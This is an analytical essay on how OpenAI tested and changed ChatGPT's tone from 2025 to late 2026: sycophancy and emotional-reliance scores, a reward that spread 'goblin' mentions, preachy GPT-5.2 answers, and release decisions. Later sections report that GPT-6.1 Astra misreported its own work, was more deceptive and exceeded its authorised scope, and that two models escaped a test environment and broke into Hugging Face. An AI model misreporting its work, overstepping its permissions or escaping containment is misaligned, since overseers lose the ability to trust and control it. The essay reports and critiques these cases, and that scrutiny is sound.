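OpenAI may still run the sycophancy evaluation before every launch. It sometimes stops reporting a test because recent models all score nearly perfectly, as it did with two older security tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. That seems an unlikely reason to leave out sycophancy results, because OpenAI thought Luna's flattery was bad enough to need an update in October 2026. A near-perfect score before that update would mean the test missed what OpenAI wanted to fix, while a poor score would have been informative to publish.

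Without a continuous series of scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Luna was more sycophantic than GPT-5 or the company had become less tolerant of flattery.

### What the emotional-reliance tests measure

OpenAI has published more about emotional reliance, by which it means unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. A model can encourage this without flattering the user. Suppose a user writes that she has stopped seeing her friends because the chatbot understands her better. If the model replies that it will always be there and that she needs nobody else, it encourages her to withdraw further. A better reply could be just as warm and suggest that she call one of those friends.

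OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had added emotional reliance to its safety risks, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's safety staff had found possible signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

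For the first version of the test, OpenAI gave models difficult conversations and had a language model judge whether each answer broke its policies on dependence. The score is the share of answers that complied. GPT-5 scored 0.507 in the version released on 15 August 2025 and 0.976 in the version released on 3 October. On a similar test for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update, which may also explain why the researchers who compared ChatGPT with the API found GPT-5 much more protective in October than in August.

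The August version was the warmer GPT-5 that OpenAI had released in response to the protests. OpenAI published no score for the cooler GPT-5 of 7 August or for GPT-4o, so the scores can't show whether the extra warmth made the model worse at discouraging dependence.

The share of unacceptable answers on this test fell by 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%, but that figure may overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was almost bound to score poorly. The company warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. It put the update's overall reduction in responses that fell short of its standards at 65–80%.

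A more serious gap in the test was that OpenAI scored only the final answer in a prewritten conversation, while people become attached to a chatbot over many exchanges. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o for Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much improved, but the model still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

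OpenAI kept emotional reliance in its tests for GPT-5.1, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025). By August 2026, it was also testing with simulated users who responded to the model's answers, and it scored every answer in the conversation. It had added a separate test with stricter standards for users under 18. The table shows the published emotional-reliance scores, where higher is better.

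| Newer model | What OpenAI scored | Previous model | Newer model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Final answers in fixed conversations | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Every answer to simulated users | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Every answer to simulated users | 0.989 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Answers under the rules for under-18s | 0.937 | 0.921 |
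| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Answers under the rules for under-18s | 0.937 | 0.927 |

The previous model in the 2026 rows is the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The 2025 and 2026 scores can't be compared because OpenAI changed the test. In September 2026, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both with simulated users and under the rules for under-18s.

A model can also score well on individual answers and still produce a fair number of bad conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unacceptable answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. If failures were independent, 55% of 20-answer conversations with Sol would contain at least one failure, compared with 20% for the older model. The real shares are probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations and the simulated users were deliberately difficult. A company worried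 about dependence should still report failure rates per conversation as well as per answer, since one bad answer in 20 is enough to make a conversation bad.

### Whether a bad score can stop a release

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over personality problems "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. If OpenAI had followed that rule a month earlier, the Model Behavior team's unease would have been enough to stop HH. The rule doesn't specify how uneasy testers must be to block a launch, or who decides.

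The August 2026 release is the best-documented case of OpenAI launching a model despite worse test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, down from 0.967 for the previous model, which OpenAI called a statistically significant regression. OpenAI described the models' results on emotional reliance and mental health as largely comparable, although Sol scored lower on both. It released Sol because it had not seen an increase in these kinds of undesirable responses when it tested the model with real users. The company said it would keep monitoring and investigate why its offline and online tests gave different results.

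This looks a little like April 2025, when good results from users outweighed a warning from another test. But the A/B test of HH measured whether people liked the answers and came back, while in 2026 OpenAI checked real conversations for the specific behaviour its offline test had flagged. That is an improvement, and it fits the promise of better A/B tests. OpenAI had already begun to measure sycophancy in A/B conversations with GPT-5.

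A small test with real users can miss a rise in rare failures, so the online result did not necessarily deserve more trust. Testers use difficult simulated conversations to make such failures common enough to count. OpenAI did not publish how many online conversations it checked or the smallest increase in failures it could have detected.

The simulated test may have been small as well. Suppose that OpenAI used the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. With *n* independent answers from each model, the fall in emotional reliance from 0.989 to 0.961 would become significant at about:

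*n* = 1.96² × (0.989 × 0.011 + 0.961 × 0.039) / 0.028² ≈ 237

Since OpenAI did not find the fall significant, the test presumably carried no more information than about 237 independent answers would, even if it included many more answers from the same conversations. "Comparable" may therefore mean only that the test was too small to establish a difference. OpenAI could have run a larger test at little expense, because both the users and the judges are software.

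OpenAI says models must meet a "safety bar", but it gives no passing score for emotional reliance in these cards. Readers can see that a model got worse but not how close it came to failing. A fixed minimum score would help, as would a limit on how much a score may fall between versions. Without that limit, a model could get slightly worse with every update and still pass each time.

Some of OpenAI's tests block releases. Before employees could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required it to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in such tests. That decision fits the broader promise OpenAI made in May 2025, which covered deception as well as personality. None of OpenAI's published accounts discussed here describes a launch stopped over a model's tone alone.

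### Notice, tone controls and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI made its product promises after the August protest. Nick Turley told Heath that if OpenAI retired GPT-4o, people should have a "heads up" on when and how. He said ChatGPT had reached a scale where users needed some predictability around major changes. He did not say how much notice they would get.

The length of notice varied. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it would retire GPT-5 three months later, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). It gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, from 29 January to 13 February 2026. The company kept Turley's promise, but the model with the most devoted users got the shorter notice. GPT-5.1 came out on 12 November 2025 and, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, left ChatGPT four months later, on 11 March 2026.

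When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in October 2026, it kept GPT-5.6 Sol in the menu as a separate option, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*. Subscribers could compare the old and new models, which most people could not do on the morning GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps selected older models available to business customers for a limited transition. Free users had no model menu as of January 2026, according to Thurrott, so advance notice could prepare them for a change but not let them postpone it.

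OpenAI also gave users more control over tone. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities. By November 2025, users could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and by January 2026 they could also adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and these controls.

The controls are a sensible response to the disagreement over warmth, but they make testing harder. If a chatbot had eight styles and three levels each of warmth and enthusiasm, users could choose among 72 combinations, and a sycophancy score for the default would cover only one of them. OpenAI did not say in its January announcement whether it had tested the settings for flattery or emotional reliance. Those tests may be especially important for users who set warmth to the maximum.

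OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because of these improvements and because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure doesn't measure how many people would have used the model if it had been easier to reach, since only paying customers had it in their menus. OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of paying customers or of all users. If it was a share of all users, and one in 20 paid, then about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. With 800 million weekly users in late 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, although the daily number was presumably lower.

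Usage figures also count a person who tried GPT-4o once that day the same as someone who talked to it for hours. When OpenAI retired the model, users revived the #keep4o campaign. OpenAI had acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some users, but this time it went ahead. It had given notice and left paying users with adjustable alternatives, so the second protest was more clearly about GPT-4o itself than the first had been. A warmth setting on another model did not replace GPT-4o for users who valued their history with it.

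### The "Code Orange" message

While OpenAI was making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users, it was also under pressure to make people return more often. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who had access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

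Two months earlier, Turley had said that usage was growing after GPT-5's launch. Both statements could be true, since a product can grow more slowly than its rivals or than its owner wants. But OpenAI knew from HH that a flattering model could do well on daily use, the measure it was again asking staff to increase.

Staff can meet a target for daily users without making a chatbot more flattering, for example through faster answers, better search or fewer mistakes. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

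OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use and harm can go together. In its study with MIT, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the result doesn't prove that the use caused the harm, but it does mean that rising usage isn't evidence that users are doing well.

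The published record doesn't show OpenAI undoing its safety work to meet the goal. In mid-October, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which Hill and Valentino-DeVries took to mean that ChatGPT could be a friend again. OpenAI published its emotional-reliance scores later that month. GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November with a chattier manner. VICE's *OpenAI Updated ChatGPT to a New, Chattier Attitude. Again* (2025) described it as more casual without being sycophantic. It is unknown whether the Code Orange influenced that model, but OpenAI had been promising a warmer default since August.

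### Fewer written rules about style

On 29 October 2026, the day of Luna's less flattering update, OpenAI also published a revised Model Spec organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision removed most of the detailed rules on style. OpenAI reasoned that the right manner depends on a user's language, culture and preferences, which the model should learn from the user's comments and context.

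This fits the move towards adjustable personalities, but it may make OpenAI's promise of better tests against the Model Spec harder to keep. A tester can easily check whether a model follows a rule against opening with a compliment. To check whether it has adapted properly to someone's preferences, the tester has to know what that person wants. Users' ratings are the obvious source, but they misled OpenAI in April 2025.

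OpenAI kept a partial safeguard. The model should still approach questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, if a user always sounds excited about his business ideas, the model should not argue that his latest one will succeed just because he seems to hope so. The rule is less clear about whether the model may infer that he likes a compliment before the criticism.

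Such inferences matter more as ChatGPT remembers more about people. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The new Model Spec has a section on using context, memory and personalisation in proportion and leaving the user in control. For example, a model comparing job offers may consider that the person earlier said they wanted predictable hours, if it states that assumption and lets the person correct it. If a model also stated its assumptions about tone, people could more easily correct the wrong ones.

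In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz considers the new version largely similar to the old one but objects to some of the deletions. OpenAI removed material on kindness and whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and he thinks these traits were never matters of style. His objection is fair if OpenAI wants them in every conversation, whatever tone a user selects. A section with examples also gives testers more to check than a broad value such as "care", although OpenAI could reply that "care" includes much of what it deleted.

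OpenAI's updated model guidelines describe how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not fully follow them and said it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. It had made the same admission about an earlier version.

### Arizona's allegations

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI under the state's consumer fraud law two weeks before these changes, filing the complaint in Maricopa County Superior Court on 14 October 2026, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. She alleges that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", and that the chatbot's design draws people in, including minors, to maximise the time they spend with it. Arizona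 was one of eight states that sued OpenAI that day, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). No court has established the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesman Eric Porterfield replied that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. He conceded that no system can be perfect and pointed to parental controls and break reminders (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). His quoted reply did not address the claim about sycophancy.

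The word "uniquely" may be hard to defend, since the Science study found the same tendency across 11 models. OpenAI published its account of the April failure and GPT-5's sycophancy scores, which counts against the claim of concealment, but it has not published HH's A/B results or a continuous series of scores since. Mayes would also have to connect the flattery to a deliberate effort to keep people talking. Internal records of how OpenAI chose between candidate models would be the most direct evidence of this, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways they might become public.

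## Later personality shifts as a test of the new process

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over personality problems even when users' ratings looked good. The personality changes in ChatGPT that have become public since then give some idea of how well the new process works, and most of them came to light only after release.

| Shift | Who noticed first | When | What confirmed it |
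|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar (November 2025) | Users | After release | No published measurement |
| GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins and gremlins | A safety researcher at OpenAI | After release | Word counts |
| GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy (corrected March 2026) | Users | After release | No published measurement |
| GPT-5.3 Instant ended answers with teasers (March 2026) | Unclear | After release | No published measurement |
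| GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins far more often (March 2026) | OpenAI staff and users | After release | Word counts for each personality setting |
| GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins (spring 2026) | OpenAI employees | During early testing | Word counts in everyday use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work (September 2026) | OpenAI, through alignment tests | Before release, which OpenAI cancelled | Two safety evaluations, with no published scores |
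| GPT-6 Luna was wordy and too flattering (October 2026) | Not disclosed | After release | A measurement of length, none of flattery |

The table probably makes OpenAI's tests look worse than they are. If testers dislike a candidate model's manner and engineers correct it before launch, the public normally never hears about it. The cases show problems that got past the checks, so they can't be used to estimate how many the checks stopped.

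### A rise in goblins

GPT-5.1, released in ChatGPT in November 2025, was chattier, and VICE's reviewer was uneasy about how strongly its tone imitated a friend's. Other users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), these complaints prompted the company to look for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

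Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, not that it mentioned goblins. The goblin habit was found because one employee happened to have seen it. The two may be related, since a model that blames a "little goblin" for a software bug sounds chummy. But OpenAI published no measurement of overfamiliarity, so it is unclear how much of the complaint was due to the references to creatures.

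OpenAI didn't pursue the matter in November because mentions of goblins "did not look especially alarming". The word could still have been very rare after a 175% rise. If it had gone from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, for example, most people would never have seen it. OpenAI has not published the rates. It conceded that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

After the launch of GPT-5.4, both OpenAI and its users noticed a much bigger increase. This time the company broke the counts down by personality setting and found that the goblins clustered in Nerdy, one of the optional personalities that had arrived with GPT-5. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. All the other settings together produced 97.5%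 of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.68 / 0.342 ≈ 78

The word "goblin" was thus about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. People who chose the Nerdy setting may have asked about fantasy games more often, which could explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. OpenAI also argued that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet trend.

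The prompt explains only part of the quirk, because a third of the goblin mentions appeared in conversations with people who had never asked ChatGPT to act as a nerdy mentor.

### How a reward for one preset affected the others

OpenAI suspected its own training, which had used reinforcement learning to teach models to follow the personality settings, with a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that a model had written to the same task during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

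OpenAI did not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16 of them. If the reward had no overall tendency to favour or penalise those words and the datasets were independent, it would have favoured them in 16 or more only about 1% of the time. So the reward probably did favour them, even if the audit was small.

Nobody intended to reward mentions of goblins. Suppose a model writes two equally correct explanations of why a program keeps crashing. One attributes the crashes to an outdated value in the program's memory, and the other to a goblin hiding there. If the Nerdy reward gives them 0.7 and 0.8 respectively, training makes the goblin slightly more likely next time, and the effect accumulates over thousands of tasks. OpenAI didn't explain why the reward had this preference. The reward was built to recognise playful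 language, and it may have scored goblins higher because they were an easy sign of it.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the same model writes the answers for every setting, and training adjusts the same internal numbers regardless of the prompt, so a habit learned in one setting can turn up in another. To see whether this had happened, OpenAI tracked the creature words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

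The same relative increase can produce very different absolute rates. If mentions of goblins tripled from 1 in 1,000 Nerdy answers to 3 in 1,000, they might have risen from 1 in 78,000 other answers to 3 in 78,000. Ordinary users would then have seen three times as many mentions as before, but still very few.

Reusing the model's own answers could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI takes some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Once a few of these examples mentioned goblins, the model learned to mention them more often, and some of its new answers could become examples in turn. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were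 legitimate.

OpenAI supported this diagnosis much better than its diagnosis of HH, for which it gave no data. This time it had counts for each setting, scores for matched answers and a record of the words' rise during training. But the parallel rise could have had another cause that affected both kinds of answer, and OpenAI wrote only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from Nerdy. It did not report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct check.

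### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. The drop is roughly what the figures imply, since mentions of goblins would have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users had begun to see them at the same rate as everyone else. It confirms that most of the mentions were in Nerdy answers, but doesn't show how the model had learned to make them.

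The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Both steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, yet mentions of goblins increased again.

This time OpenAI's own employees noticed the problem as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The company added an instruction to the prompt, and outsiders found it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, days before OpenAI explained it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins and several other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI had used the same kind of stopgap against HH's flattery. It also published a command for Codex users who wanted the goblins back.

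By the time staff understood the cause, they could only patch the new model, delay it or repeat some of its training. A patch was sensible for a harmless tic, but staff would have had the same options if the trait had been more serious.

OpenAI could have found the tic earlier by comparing how often the old and new models used every word, but this would have required many answers. At the same invented rates of 4 and 11 goblins per 100,000 answers, the expected counts in 300,000 answers from each model are 12 and 33. A gap that size would arise by chance about once in 400 comparisons, which is convincing if someone already suspected the word. But a search through 50,000 equally common words would produce more than 100 such gaps by chance alone. It would take about a million answers per model, with expected counts of 40 and 110, to clearly distinguish the increase in goblins from these chance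 gaps.

Testing each personality separately would have required far fewer answers. If the overall rate was 11 in 100,000 and Nerdy accounted for the same share of goblin mentions that OpenAI found with GPT-5.4, then 10,000 Nerdy answers would contain about 29 mentions. The same number of answers from the other settings would probably contain none.

### Correcting the tone of GPT-5.2

Condescension is harder to measure than mentions of goblins, which were easy to count once somebody thought to look for the word. In early 2026, many users complained that conversations with ChatGPT felt like therapy sessions, as if they were in some kind of crisis, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality*. They were talking to GPT-5.2 Instant, the quick version that answered most everyday questions.

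OpenAI launched GPT-5.2's replacement on 3 March 2026. In the launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, the company agreed that GPT-5.2 could sound "cringe", overbearing and preachy, and that it made unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. In one example, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 began by assuring them that they weren't broken, although nobody had suggested they were. OpenAI said the new model would also use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

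A test for flattery might not have caught this, because telling a healthy person that they aren't broken is neither praise nor agreement. A judge scoring the answer for empathy might reward it. The problem may have been a side effect of the mental health training that OpenAI added in October 2025, if the model learned to treat ordinary questions as signs of distress. OpenAI has not named a cause, so this is a guess.

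The company wrote that tone problems "don't always show up in benchmarks" and that the update directly reflected user feedback. It published accuracy figures, including 26.8% fewer invented facts on high-stakes questions when the model could search the web, but it illustrated tone with pairs of sample answers rather than figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) covers safety and health and doesn't measure tone either.

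Even the samples are less convincing than OpenAI's commentary on them. The company praised GPT-5.3 for dropping the unhelpful opening about love, but the new answer still later reassures the user that they "might not be the problem" and that their situation is not a personal failure. It also tells them what they want from a relationship, based on how they talk about it. The model may have taken this from earlier conversations, but a reader who found GPT-5.2 presumptuous could reasonably object to GPT-5.3 too.

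The launch post already showed the phrasing that drew the next complaint. Three of the new model's four sample answers use "If you want" in their closing lines. In one, the model offers to explain why the baseball off-season felt quieter than expected, and adds that this is "actually an interesting signal" about the sport's next phase. About two weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". The release note, quoted in TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026), gave "If you want…" as the first example.

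The article's writer had already published instructions for suppressing the teasers, but thought that OpenAI had noticed them independently and was already working on a fix, so it is unclear who noticed them first. It seems fairly clear that people at OpenAI had seen these endings before the launch, since they chose the samples, and that nobody there either considered them a fault or thought they were bad enough to delay the release.

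The teasers probably predate GPT-5.3, though TechRadar called them a quirk of the latest model. Two of the GPT-5.2 samples in the same launch post end with similar offers, and in 2025 Surge's evaluators had already found GPT-5's invitations to continue formulaic. Before that, the Model Behavior team had objected to HH's eagerness to keep the conversation going. GPT-5.3 may have used teasers more often or made them sound more like clickbait, but OpenAI published no counts, although it could have counted "If you want" about as easily as "goblin".

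### A tone fix with weaker safety scores

GPT-5.3 Instant also scored lower than GPT-5.2 on self-harm, both in fixed conversations and in longer ones with simulated users. OpenAI had introduced the simulated-user tests just before this launch. The company released the model after finding no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in conversations from its online experiments. It promised to monitor the model and investigate why the offline and online results differed.

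OpenAI gave nearly the same explanation in August 2026 as in March when it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a lower self-harm score, and it promised the same investigation. Whatever staff learned after March evidently hadn't removed the discrepancy five months later. Making such an exception once might be good judgement about a flawed test, but making it twice makes the lack of a published passing score harder to excuse.

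In the post about the tone changes, OpenAI also said it was trying to keep ChatGPT's personality more consistent across conversations and updates. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it brought the Instant and Thinking versions closer together in tone and behaviour. This matters because ChatGPT can pass a sensitive conversation to another model partway through, as Turley confirmed in September 2025, and testing each model separately would not reveal the resulting change of manner. Similar tones make the switch less jarring but also make it harder for users to notice that a different model is answering.

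### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do without checking with the user.

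Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. It did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify them. But Jain also said Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

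OpenAI's decision to hold Astra back is the clearest case of the company letting a bad internal result outweigh a model's gains. In April 2025 it had done the opposite with HH. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The paper also describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to the public.

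This case is weaker evidence about personality. If an agent says a program passed all its tests but never ran them, testers can check that claim against a log of what the agent did. Testers can't use a log to settle whether a compliment was excessive, so objections to a model's tone are usually harder to support. The stakes also differed. Since July, two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, so the company had urgent reasons to hold back an agent that exceeded its instructions.

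Astra's failure involved how the model communicated with users, so it was closer to April's problem than a failure on a dangerous-biology test would have been. Nine days after the cancellation, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for two other models. It has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, the two areas where Astra fell short.

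### A terser, less flattering Luna

GPT-6 Luna, one of the models in that card, reached ChatGPT's free users in early October 2026. The version that replaced it on 29 October was supposed to cut the compliments and encouragement that often came before the useful part of an answer, such as an "Excellent question!" at the top, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*

OpenAI has not disclosed whether users, staff or a test prompted the change. The more flattering version had passed the company's release checks only three weeks earlier.

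Besides the rise in factual errors and the lower score on mental health, the addendum to the system card reported lower scores on all four versions of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions. Infobae (2026) gives the figures:

| | Luna, 7 October | Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
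| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |

The answers were 12% shorter, but brevity alone probably doesn't explain the loss. The main score still fell by 2.2 points after being adjusted for length, which matters because longer answers have more room for the points a grader wants to see. The biggest drop was on the hardest questions. When OpenAI corrected GPT-5.2's tone in March, the unadjusted HealthBench score also fell, from 55.4 to 54.1, although the answers were slightly longer. Two cases don't establish that changing a model's tone reduces its accuracy, but they are a good reason to rerun the health tests after every adjustment.

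The addendum, as Infobae describes it, includes no measurement of flattery, and neither does the release note. OpenAI could have compared the two versions of Luna in real conversations, as it had done with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and reported the result in one sentence.

Flattery's role in the decision is also uncertain. Luna mostly serves people who pay little or nothing, and shorter answers are cheaper to produce. If cost was the main reason, the drop in flattery could be small. Anyone who saved answers from the first three weeks could check by sending the same prompts to the current version and counting the unearned compliments in both sets, without knowing which version wrote each answer.
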